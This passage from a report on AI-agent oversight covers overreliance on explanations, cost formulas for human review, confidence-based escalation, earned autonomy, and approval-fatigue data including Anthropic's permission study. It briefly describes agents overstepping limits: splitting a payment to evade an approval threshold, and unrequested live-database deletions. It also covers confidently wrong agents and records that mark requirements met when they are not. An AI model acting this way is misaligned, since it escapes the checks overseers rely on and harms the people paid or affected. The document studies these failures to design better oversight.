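One way to discourage people from accepting explanations without examining them can be to make them form their own view first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with photographs of meals. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with one that had fewer but a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. It suggested replacements and gave figures for flavour and carbohydrates as its explanation.

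Some people saw the suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to decide first and could then revise their choice, or wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The researchers analysed the answers of 199 people. On the questions that the AI got wrong, the results were as follows:

| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
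| Picked the right ingredient to remove | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Removed the ingredient that the AI named | – | 64% | 48% |
| Got the whole replacement right | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Making people think first helped when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse than people who had never seen its suggestion. It made no difference to average performance across all the questions. The evidence that it reduced overreliance comes from people's choice of ingredient. For the whole decision, the share of people who followed the AI's wrong suggestion fell only from 30% to 26%, which could easily be chance.

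The study only weakly supports its reputation for showing that people dislike being made to think. Participants found the system more complex when it made them think, but the average difference in how much they wanted to use it was small and not statistically significant. The stronger evidence is a correlation: people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A company that chooses between two displays by asking its clerks which they prefer may therefore pick the one that lets more errors through.

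The benefit was also uneven. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy mental effort improved from 2% to 11% on the whole decision, while the others went from 3% to 6%, again within the range of chance.

### Making it cheaper to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, rather than simply being gullible. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so it made sense to skip the check.

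In five studies, 731 people had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some versions, it also highlighted the path to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path ran through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

The highlighted path made no clear difference on small and medium mazes. On large ones, 50 squares by 50, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong exits. Tracing a coloured line takes much less time than solving a maze that size. When the AI instead described its path in words ("left, up, right, up"), people did no better than when it gave only the answer. The written directions contained the same information, but matching them to the maze took too much work.

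Two other results fit this account. People accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. When the display turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit. Only 15 people saw that version, and the study was exploratory, so the exact figure of zero isn't very reliable.

The maze experiment also shows that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. There was no real AI, so the highlighted path couldn't have described any machine's reasoning. It helped because people could compare it with the maze's walls.

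An office clerk weighs the likely loss against the trouble of checking, much as the agent should when it decides whether to ask a question. An explanation can't reduce the loss much, but it can cut the time spent checking from minutes to seconds. This assumes the loss matters to the clerk. If her manager counts only how many invoices she clears, she has a good reason not to check even when checking is easy.

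The maze result may not carry over to many office decisions, because a maze has walls that everyone can see and one correct exit. Anyone can see that a line drawn through a wall is wrong, but there is no equally clear way to check whether a supplier's excuse for a late delivery is believable. The result probably applies best to decisions that rest on documents, such as matching an account number, and worst to matters of judgement.

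### Newer tests with language models

All three experiments predate today's chatbots and agents. Newer studies have mostly had similar results, although none of those below exactly repeats an older design.

In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people judged chains of thought in which researchers had planted errors. Their trust in the model depended mainly on whether they agreed with its final answer, even when the reasoning was flawed. People who agreed more and trusted more also found fewer errors. Missing steps were especially hard to notice, perhaps because readers fill in the gaps without realising it. Someone reading an agent's explanation may therefore miss a step the agent forgot.

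*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted plausible false statements in a chatbot's answers and followed 77 people through three tasks. People whose work contained more of the false material kept going back to the chatbot's answers throughout the task. People can evidently look at an answer often without checking it, so a log showing that a clerk opened an explanation is weak evidence that the clerk checked it.

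Experienced users take shortcuts too. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on software developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite work showing that people mistake fluent writing or citations for accuracy.

### Reading an agent's record of its steps

The problem is harder with agents because there are many steps to explain. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied whether people can find an agent's errors from the record of what it did. The agent, Magentic-UI, browses websites and shows its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots. The researchers ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company.

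In the first study, people used the agent as it was, with three tasks running at once. One task asked how much a family with two small children would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of day tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of those six people noticed, but none of the three got to the right figure. One participant saw that the agent had left the official website and decided to trust it anyway.

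For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with links to the evidence, and a specification that listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. People recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The specification also took longest, at almost nine minutes per task compared with six and a half for the others. People used each display on different tasks, which may explain some of the gap.

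People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which is perhaps more informative than the percentages. A flowchart makes this mistake easy because it shows that the agent visited the right page but not that it misread the price there. An invoice agent that reports "checked the supplier record" reassures people in the same way.

The third study compared an improved specification with the existing display. The specification linked each requirement and assumption to the matching place in the record and marked requirements as met, unknown or contradicted. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and could look things up online.

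| Result | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The rise in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the whole improvement came from rejecting two fewer right answers with the new one.

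The display did change how sure people felt when they were wrong. This is the only effect in the study whose margin of error excludes zero, and it barely does. The researchers suspect the cause was the green check marks, which appeared whenever the agent recorded a requirement as met, whether or not it was. With 12 people, the study can't rule out a useful improvement in accuracy, and the freedom to search online may have reduced the difference between the two displays. But the study gives a company no reason to assume that a tidier record will make its clerks better at finding mistakes.

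### Asking for explanations that are quick to check

The experiments support a fairly modest rule of asking for explanations that people can check against evidence faster than they could redo the task, and testing those explanations on cases where the system is wrong.

"The bank details look legitimate" fails the first half of that rule, because the clerk can only check it by doing the whole comparison herself. "The invoice has an account ending in 4417 and the supplier record has one ending in 9082" passes if both documents are on her screen with the numbers marked. She can then see the difference without having to trust the agent, and it hardly matters whether that difference is why the agent stopped.

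"I found no notice of new bank details" is harder to check, because the clerk would have to search the mailbox again to confirm it. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies had the same problem and wanted to see what the agent had looked for but not found. The agent can list the folders and search terms it used, which at least lets the clerk spot a careless search. For an important payment, phoning the supplier is quicker and more reliable than relying on any account of the search.

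The second half of the rule is easy to neglect because most of an agent's decisions are right. Suppose the company measures how well its clerks review 1,000 invoices, ten of them wrong, with and without a written explanation from the agent. The results below are invented, as were the earlier costs of 500 euros per wrong payment and 5 euros per investigation, but they follow the pattern Bansal and colleagues found in tests with beer reviews and logic questions.

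| Invented results for 1,000 invoices | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound invoices approved (of 990) | 960 | 980 |
| Wrong invoices stopped (of 10) | 8 | 5 |
| Correct decisions | 96.8% | 98.5% |
| Cost of missed errors and investigations | 1,190 euros | 2,575 euros |

The explanation improves accuracy but more than doubles the cost, because the clerks approve three more wrong payments. A company should therefore separately report the share of wrong invoices that clerks stop, the share of sound invoices they approve, and the time they take.

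Ten wrong invoices are too few for a reliable comparison. The company can collect more from past mistakes and give them to clerks who don't know the outcome. All the clerks would see the recommendation and the documents, but only some would see the explanation. If those who see the explanation stop fewer wrong invoices, the company should leave it off the clerks' screens and keep it in the auditor's record.

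## Choosing which actions need a person's approval

How many invoices clerks should review also depends on the share of wrong ones they catch. Reviewing even fairly small payments can be worthwhile if clerks catch most mistakes, but the fewer they catch, the more expensive a potential mistake must be to justify their time.

### When a review pays for itself

Requiring approval makes financial sense when it prevents more loss than it causes:

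*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *k*

The terms, with invented figures for the invoice agent, are:

- *p* is the chance that an action is wrong (1%).
- *d* is the catch rate, the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops.
- *L* is the loss when a wrong action goes through (500 euros on average).
- *c* is the cost of one review, which the company pays whether or not the action is sound (1 euro).
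- *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of sound actions that the reviewer blocks (2%).
- *k* is the cost of blocking a sound action (20 euros: 5 for the clerk's investigation, and the rest for late fees and an annoyed supplier).

The left side is the loss that a review prevents on average. The right side is the company's cost for the review itself and for false alarms. The 1 − *p* is there because false alarms can only happen with sound actions.

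If the reviewer never makes a mistake, the formula becomes *p* × *L* > *c*, which is the rule in "Setting the goal" for when an agent should ask a question. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) calls this rule the standard cost-loss model. The longer formula matters because real reviewers miss some errors and block some sound work.

For the invoice agent, the right side is about 1.40 euros per invoice, made up of 1 euro for the review and 40 cents for false alarms. The clerks catch 80% of wrong payments, which means they stop one in 0.8% of reviews. A review therefore saves money on average if a wrong payment costs more than 1.40 ÷ 0.008, or about 175 euros. The table shows the same calculation for a worse reviewer and for a better agent.

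| Wrong invoices | Catch rate | Review pays if a wrong payment costs more than | Result of reviewing all 1,000 invoices, at 500 euros per wrong payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | about 175 euros | saves about 2,600 euros a day |
| 1% | 13.6% | about 1,026 euros | loses about 720 euros a day |
| 0.2% | 80% | about 875 euros | loses about 600 euros a day |

The 13.6% comes from a study, described in the next section, of people approving a coding agent's commands. Clerks who check invoices may do much better. But at 500 euros per wrong payment, the review loses money if the catch rate is below about 28%. A company that has never measured its clerks' catch rate therefore doesn't know whether the review saves money.

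The last row shows the effect of a better goal. The more cautious instruction in "Setting the goal" cut wrong payments from ten a day to two. With so few errors left, reviewing every invoice costs more than it saves, even with good reviewers.

The workload is 33 hours a day in every row. A single clerk would get through 240 invoices in eight hours and leave 760 in the queue.

### What the formula leaves out

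The formula has a fixed catch rate, although the rate may depend on how much the clerk has to review. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by a coding agent, many of them deliberately hard to judge. The simulated reviewer made no mistakes up to a set number of reviews and became less reliable with each one after that. When that number was 50, 22% of the dangerous actions got through if the reviewer saw 72% of all actions, and 39% if the reviewer saw everything. Turan assumed this pattern of fatigue and didn't test it on people, so we can't infer much about real clerks from the percentages. But if attention does decline in roughly this way, adding reviews can reduce safety.

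The formula includes only part of the delay caused by review. The 20 euros cover the delay to sound invoices that a clerk blocks, but not the time that the sound invoices she approves spend in the queue. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives a similar rule for documents such as invoices and lists queueing, errors that reviewers introduce, and errors that occur together as its omissions.

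Errors can occur together because one leads to the next. If the agent saves a wrong account number in a supplier's record, every later payment to that supplier goes astray. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by letting the harm from an unreviewed action grow with the share of actions that nobody reviews. The cheapest share to leave unreviewed is then

*a* = (*c* − *h*) ÷ (2 × β × *h*)

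where *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action before any spreading, and β measures how strongly errors spread. The formula applies when *h* is smaller than the review cost *c* and the result lies between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, *h* is a third of the review cost. A simple comparison would say to review nothing, but the model says to review about a fifth of actions. The paper presents this as a conceptual model, and the value of β in the example doesn't come from measurements of real agents. It is a good reason to review some cheap actions that feed into many later ones, but it can't tell a company how many.

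Errors also occur together when the same case fools both the agent and the clerk. An average catch rate of 80% might consist of 95% for duplicate invoices and 10% for skilful forgeries. If the forgeries also cost the most, the average greatly overstates the review's value. The company should therefore calculate the saving for each type of error separately.

Averages are a poor guide to losses the company couldn't survive. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 5 million euros has the same expected cost as a certain loss of 500 euros. A small firm can pay 500 euros, but losing 5 million might bankrupt it. If an insurer will cover the larger loss, the company can use the premium in its calculation. Otherwise, the company has to decide how much of that risk it can bear.

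*L* also tends to include only the company's own losses. If the agent wrongly withholds the freelance designer's payment, the company may lose nothing, while she can't pay her rent. The company can add other people's losses to the calculation, but it can't assign a value to a right in this way. Where the law entitles her to have a person reconsider a decision, the company must provide that review regardless of the calculation.

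### Sorting actions by loss and reversibility

A company can't estimate six numbers for every action an agent takes, so it needs to group the actions first. It can sort most of them by how much damage a mistake would do and whether somebody could undo it.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) turns these questions into a sequence of checks. Software first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends everything else to a person. This order ensures that actions nobody anticipated go to a person. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides actions similarly and adds that people should also review actions that are new, actions that reach outside the organisation, and actions the agent has little confidence in.

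For the invoice agent, the sorting could look like this:

| | Someone can undo it in time | Nobody can easily undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Small loss | Matching invoices to orders: no approval | Paying 40 euros to a known account: no approval, but clerks check a sample |
| Large loss | Queueing a large payment to a known account, which a clerk can cancel until four o'clock: the clerk watches the queue | Changing a supplier's bank details, or making a first payment to a new supplier: approval beforehand |

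Raising its own payment limit would be on the forbidden list.

An action that people can undo in principle still belongs in the second column if they are unlikely to notice a mistake before it does harm. A wrong payment in the queue is easy to cancel at three o'clock, but by five the company has to ask a stranger to send the money back. The company can also move actions from the second column to the first. For example, holding first payments to new suppliers for two days gives the real supplier or the bank time to raise a problem, and it may cost less than a closer review.

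A limit based on value needs protection against splitting. If payments above 10,000 euros need approval, an agent that is repeatedly blocked by the limit might pay a 24,000-euro invoice in three parts, and a fraudulent supplier might send three smaller invoices instead of one. A second limit on the weekly total per supplier would catch both.

Limits also go out of date. *TRACE* (2026) describes a case in which an agent handles a $45,000 invoice. The agent's written procedure exempts invoices under $50,000 from review by the purchasing department, but the company has since lowered the threshold to $25,000. The supplier's record is marked as requiring purchasing's review, and the order lists that department's approval as pending. The agent finds that the amounts match and proceeds, because its procedure doesn't include checking either field. A safer design keeps the threshold in one place,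 where the payment software enforces it, so that an old copy in the agent's instructions can't override it.

Customers may want their own limits. A McKinsey survey of 46,000 bank customers, reported in CNA's *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says*, found that 72% of those who use AI would let an agent carry out one financial task, but would cap the payments it could approve by itself at $500. Customers' comfort with a cap like this is a legitimate reason to set one, even if the cost formula would give a different limit.

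### Approving a plan, a batch or a single step

A company that requires approval for an action must also choose what the person approves. ITmedia (2026), in a Japanese version of an article by the research firm Gartner, describes four points at which a person can check an agent's work: before it acts, when it pauses because something is unclear, before anyone receives the result, and afterwards, on a sample of the work. It recommends checking before the agent acts only where a wrong action would do more harm than the delay.

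Approving a plan takes the least effort. In the morning the agent might propose to pay 950 invoices, refer 50 and leave overdue ones until tomorrow. The clerk can correct the misunderstanding about overdue invoices in one sentence, before it affects anything. But she can't tell from the plan whether the agent will carry it out properly. In the fruit-fly analysis, a person who only approved the plan would have missed the error, because the agent departed from the laboratory's method. If the agent makes an important change to the plan, it should need a new approval.

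A batch lets the approver compare cases. In a list of the day's payments sorted by bank account, she may notice that two suppliers share an account, which she would almost certainly miss if she approved the payments one at a time. But a single click releases everything, so a useful batch screen puts the unusual payments at the top and lets her remove some without stopping the rest.

Requiring a person to approve individual steps makes most sense for actions in the bottom right of the table above, where one mistake can do lasting damage. Requiring approval for every step works badly because most of an agent's steps are hard to judge on their own. For example, a person can't tell whether an agent should open last year's order file without knowing what the agent will use it for.

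The invoice company could combine all three by having a person approve the plan, the four o'clock batch as a whole, and each change of bank details separately.

### Escalating by estimated risk

Fixed groups treat all the payments in a group alike. If the agent or another program can estimate the risk of each payment, the company can send the riskiest to a clerk and leave the others alone. Rearranging the cost formula gives the level of risk at which a review starts to pay:

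*p* > (*c* + *f* × *k*) ÷ (*d* × *L* + *f* × *k*)

| Loss from a wrong payment | Review if the chance of an error exceeds (80% catch rate) |
|---|---|
| 50 euros | 3.5% |
| 500 euros | 0.35% |
| 5,000 euros | 0.035% |

For a typical invoice, then, the agent should go ahead without review only if it is more than 99.65% sure. This threshold is useful only if the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning that about 99% of the payments it rates as 99% certain are correct. If it reports 99.9% confidence for a group of payments of which only 99% are correct, no clerk will see them, and the company loses about 2.60 euros more per payment, on average, than if a clerk had reviewed them. An underconfident agent fills the clerk's queue with correct invoices.

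In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that the expected loss rises with the size of such a bias. They also tested eight language models on records of real human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or a guest cancelled a hotel booking. Each model predicted the decision, then chose whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a person. In most of the tests, the researchers told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was on similar cases.

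The models differed widely in how sure they had to be before deciding a case themselves. GPT-5-mini escalated half of its cases when the stated accuracy was 53%, while Llama 3.3 70B still escalated more than half at the highest accuracies. Larger models weren't consistently more or less cautious. When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure and inferred the models' confidence from how often they escalated, the models overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the combinations of model and condition.

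Averages can hide this. GPT-5-mini's estimated accuracy was 80% overall, close to its true accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on spotting toxic comments. A company that tests an agent's confidence on all its invoices together could miss the same kind of problem with invoices from foreign suppliers.

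Some models benefited more than others from being told how bad mistakes were. Telling the smaller Qwen model that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating raised its share of correct choices only from 62.0% to 63.9%. The share reached 78.8% when the model could also reason at length first. GPT-5-mini went from 64.7% to 87.1% with both changes. Newer and larger models may well do better, but the task was also easier than the invoice agent's. At that ratio, a model only has to judge whether it is more than 75% sure, while the invoice agent has to distinguish 99.65% from 99%.

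Evidence from financial documents suggests that a model's own confidence isn't reliable enough to determine when a person must approve. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) measured how many fields, such as dates and amounts, software could approve without a person while keeping errors among them at or below 10%. Using the models' own signals, including whether they gave the same answer when asked repeatedly, the share was between 0.1% and 7.0%. Combining several kinds of evidence, including validation checks and agreement between two different models, raised it to 49.4% on one set of documents, or 28.1% with a 5% error limit. Even a 5% limit is far too loose for payments, so the result supports outside checks much more than letting the agent decide.

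Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, reaches a compatible conclusion from theory alone: better calibration helps more than a cleverer rule for choosing who handles a case, and the most damaging cases are those where the agent is confidently wrong. No threshold can catch these cases, because the agent reports a low risk.

The company can still use estimated risk if it doesn't rely on a single number from the agent. It can compare past estimates with actual outcomes for each type of invoice and adjust new estimates accordingly. It can also keep the fixed triggers from the written specification, such as a missing order.

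*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that when people can't do every worthwhile review, the fixed number they can do should go to the cases with the largest expected saving, which aren't always the cases most likely to be wrong. Reviewing an invoice with a 5% chance of error and a possible loss of 40 euros saves about 20 cents after costs, while reviewing one with a 0.5% chance and a possible loss of 4,000 euros saves more than 14 euros. The clerk who can review 240 invoices a day should see the second kind first. Because the reviews that save the most are done first, a second clerk would save less than the first.

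### Reviewing a random sample of the rest

When an agent escalates invoices by risk, clerks never see the ones it wrongly rates as safe. Random checks are the easiest way to find them. A check that covers one payment in twenty can't prevent many losses, so its main purpose is to measure how often the agent is wrong.

Suppose a clerk checks 50 randomly chosen payments a day, which takes her an hour and forty minutes at two minutes each. If 1% of payments are wrong and she catches 80% of the errors in the payments she checks, she has about an 87% chance of catching at least one error in a five-day week. If something breaks and the error rate jumps to 5%, she has about the same chance of catching one on the first day.

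The sample has to be random, and the agent shouldn't be able to choose or predict it. Rare types of payment need a higher sampling rate, or the clerk will hardly ever see one. Nobody is waiting for the money, so she has time to check payments against the suppliers' own statements, as the written specification requires.

Lonkar proposes recording whether a reviewer corrected an error, accepted one, changed something that had been right, or passed an unclear case on. Once someone has established the correct answers, the company can use these counts to estimate its own values for *p*, *d* and *f* in the cost formula instead of guessing them.

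### What oversight costs in practice

Recent press coverage makes oversight sound like the main expense of running an agent. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by a technology officer at the software company MongoDB, cites McKinsey's claim that oversight accounted for 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption* takes the same figure from a later McKinsey report.

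The original claim, in McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026), concerns only one kind of task, customer service in banking, where tokens "frequently" make up 20 to 25% of the variable costs and human oversight 70 to 75%. This excludes fixed costs, which are infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. McKinsey doesn't say how many banks it looked at or how it arrived at the figures. The Tribune then quotes a figure of 60%, which is easy to mistake for another estimate of oversight. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Is that AI agent worth it?*, the 60% is the share of an agentic task's cost that goes into refining answers after the first attempt.

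Even an accurate percentage wouldn't show that a company spends too much on oversight. If the tokens for one invoice cost 40 cents (another invented figure) and the review costs 1 euro, oversight is 71% of those two costs, mainly because the agent is cheap. But with a catch rate of 80%, the review also prevents 4 euros of losses.

The figure is better evidence that review costs enough to justify choosing carefully what to review. McKinsey expects risk and other experts to review 10 to 20% of an agent's runs in customer onboarding. According to The Tribune, the later report lists checking samples instead of every output among measures that could together cut costs by more than half, but it warns that regulated banking functions need particular care.

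*MADP* (2026) gives more detail on one document-processing system. People reviewed the 15% of documents that the system flagged:

| | All manual | No human review | 15% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff | 23 | 4 | 7 |
| Processing time per document | 120 seconds | 6 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Accuracy | – | 85% | 98.5% |

The four staff in the middle column don't include anyone to correct the errors later, so skipping review saves less than it appears to.

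The accuracy figures also imply very precise flagging. If they count whole documents, reviewers corrected errors in 13.5% of all documents while looking at only 15%, so about nine in ten of the documents they reviewed contained errors. The confidence results above suggest that many systems would flag far less precisely, so a company should test its own flagging before it plans on staffing at that level.

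### Letting an agent earn autonomy

In May 2026, scientists, officials and AI companies met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety. A companion report to the resulting 2026 Singapore Consensus gives ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Under the tenth, on human oversight, people should make decisions at defined points in a long task, since they can't approve every action. Those points are chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is. People can approve actions beforehand, monitor them live, review them in batches or oversee them with the help of other AI systems.

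Under the same principle, agents should start with strict approval requirements, which the deployer relaxes as the agents prove reliable. The Consensus recommends that developers base an agent's autonomy on performance data instead of fixing it in advance. It draws on AI companies' stated practices, published research and government frameworks, and it acknowledges that the evidence behind its ten principles varies a good deal.

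Risk-based approval follows quite directly from the cost formula. Earned autonomy depends on how much a good record proves, and for rare errors that is surprisingly little. An agent that has made no mistakes so far may just not have met the cases it gets wrong. If its true error rate is *p* and its errors are independent, the chance of *n* correct actions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, the company needs enough correct actions to bring that chance down to 5%:

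| Error rate to rule out | Correct actions needed without a single error |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Dividing three by an error rate gives roughly the number of clean reviews needed to rule out that rate. The company also needs to know that the actions were correct, which a lack of complaints doesn't establish. If clerks notice only 80% of errors, ruling out a 1% error rate takes 373 clean reviews instead of 299.

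For the invoice agent, 1,000 correct payments take one day and suggest an error rate below 0.3%. But if only five of those invoices involve new bank details, getting all five right rules out only an error rate above 45% for such changes. An agent that gets a third of these changes wrong would still have a good chance of getting all five right on at least one day each week.

Waiting longer helps, but not enough for the most dangerous actions. Suppose a fraudulent change of bank details costs 20,000 euros, and a proper check with a phone call takes ten minutes and costs 5 euros. With the other figures unchanged, the check is worthwhile unless fewer than about 1 in 3,000 changes are wrong. Proving that the error rate is that low takes almost 8,900 correct changes, or about seven years at five a day. Meanwhile the checks cost 25 euros a day, so there is little reason to drop them.

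A long record of correct payments can be weaker evidence than its length suggests, for several reasons. Lonkar points out that invoices from one supplier aren't independent, so 299 correct payments to the same printing firm are little evidence that the agent will pay other suppliers correctly. An update to the model can change how the agent behaves, and the old record then describes a different system. Fraudsters may also wait until the company relaxes its checks. If clerks have been approving payments, the record should count what the agent proposed, because counting only the payments that went through would hide the mistakes the clerks caught.

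Earned autonomy therefore works best when it is granted for one type of action at a time. Within a few weeks, the invoice agent might earn the right to pay known suppliers without approval, while changes to bank details always need the clerk's approval. After a serious error or a change of model, the old approval requirements should return until the agent has built up a new record.

### Where the harm is grave or a right is at stake

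Some people would require approval for every step that could cause grave harm or affect someone's rights, regardless of the formula's result. One reason is that the formula is least reliable for these steps. When the possible loss is enormous, the result depends on whether the chance of an error is one in ten thousand or one in a million, and hardly any company has the data to tell.

Another reason is that rights belong to individuals. The agent is right about most freelancers, but that doesn't help the designer who loses her contract. The piece in The Business Times similarly says that a checkpoint may remain necessary for audit or accountability even if the reviewer rarely intervenes. Decisions that affect people's rights are also often few, so reviewing them may take little extra time.

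However, approving every step uses up attention that the important step needs. It can also hide a danger that is spread across several requests. Suppose a forged message tells the invoice agent that a supplier has a new email address. The agent asks to update the address, then to email it for confirmation of new bank details, and then to enter the details it receives. Each request makes sense given the one before, so a clerk could approve all three without noticing that the only confirmation came from the forger.

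Waiting for approval can also do harm. If a bank's AI agent spots a stolen card, the thief can keep spending until someone approves the block. And if the reviewer can't realistically judge the action, her approval only adds a false sense of safety, which was Green's objection to many laws that require human oversight.

It is better to require approval for the step that would cause the harm, and to show the reviewer everything that led up to it. In the forged-email case, the clerk would see one request to change the bank details, along with the old address, the new one and the date of the switch. She would have time to phone the supplier on the old number. If even a well-informed reviewer couldn't spot the error, the company shouldn't give the agent that power, even with approval.

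Protective steps can follow a looser rule. The bank's agent can block the card at once if the customer can quickly get a person to unblock it, and the invoice agent can hold a suspicious payment without approval. A long hold can harm the designer, though, so a clerk must release the payment or tell her why not by a set deadline.

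## Making approval work

In the invented invoice example, a review costs more than it saves unless the clerk catches at least 28% of wrong payments. People who approve an agent's actions one after another can catch a much smaller share. Their catch rate probably depends on how often the agent asks, what the request shows and how much effort it takes to say no. The company can change all three.

### What an approver has to do in a few seconds

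Suppose the invoice agent asks, "Update bank details for supplier 3108?" The request doesn't include what the clerk needs to answer properly, so she has to find out what would change, whether anyone asked for the change, how much money would go to the wrong account if it was wrong, and whether she could get it back.

She is also likely to decide quickly. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Those who had to approve all 18 actions spent 142 seconds in total, about eight seconds per action.

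Reviewers struggle to stay attentive when most requests are harmless. If 1% of invoices are wrong and a clerk approves twenty without reading them, there is an 82% chance that all twenty are correct. If one is wrong, she may not find out until the supplier complains weeks later. Careless approval is therefore faster and feels much the same as careful approval.

Refusing a request takes more effort than approving it. A reviewer can approve with one click, but if she refuses, the task may stop, and she has to work out what the agent should do instead. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) said that reviewing every request defeats the point of being faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

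The request also shows her an answer before she has thought about the question, which makes automation bias more likely. In the meal experiment from the section on explanations, people who were immediately shown a wrong suggestion from the AI did far worse than people who had no AI.

Approval fatigue builds up as requests accumulate, so asking less often should help. But asking less often does nothing about automation bias, a person's readiness to accept whatever the agent proposes, which can affect even the first request of the day.

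Salerno and her co-authors also surveyed 107 software practitioners about how they handle requests from programming agents. 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is a sensible use of limited attention if the request makes the danger clear. These are self-reports, so practitioners are probably less careful than the figures suggest.

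### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) contains unusually detailed figures on approval in practice. The company published them to explain why its programming agent would stop asking people for permission by default and rely on an automated check instead.

Users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval. Many people also avoided the requests. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer) run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

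The 97% approval rate proves very little by itself. The invoice clerk in the last section catches 80% of wrong payments and blocks 2% of sound ones. She would refuse about 28 of 1,000 invoices, so her approval rate would also be 97%. Someone who refused 3% of invoices at random would have the same rate but be useless as a check.

The 39% figure suggests that people engage with plans, perhaps because a plan arrives once, describes the work in terms of the goal and is still easy to change. It doesn't show how many errors people catch, because users may often reject a plan just because they want the work done differently.

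To measure how many dangerous commands people stop, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them programming work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it never ran anything dangerous. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

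The published totals also show how often the two agreed:

| Number of dangerous commands | Automated check blocked it | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the check and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone. Testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check let through. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's, so the commands that got past the check seem to have been harder for people too.

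Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the most obvious explanation for the drop, but the testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest all along. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, because even fresh testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

### How much the tester study proves

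Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supports a change it wanted to make. The announcement also gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have caught 100% of the dangerous ones.

The testers had less reason to be careful than a programmer at work, since they were not working on their own projects and a disaster would have had no consequences for them. In the maze experiment described earlier, people accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them more money. On the other hand, people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. The planted command was also meant to be clearly dangerous, while an agent's real mistakes often look like reasonable work.

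Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious the harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The comparison wasn't randomised, and people who work with live databases may prefer to approve actions by hand, which could explain some of the difference.

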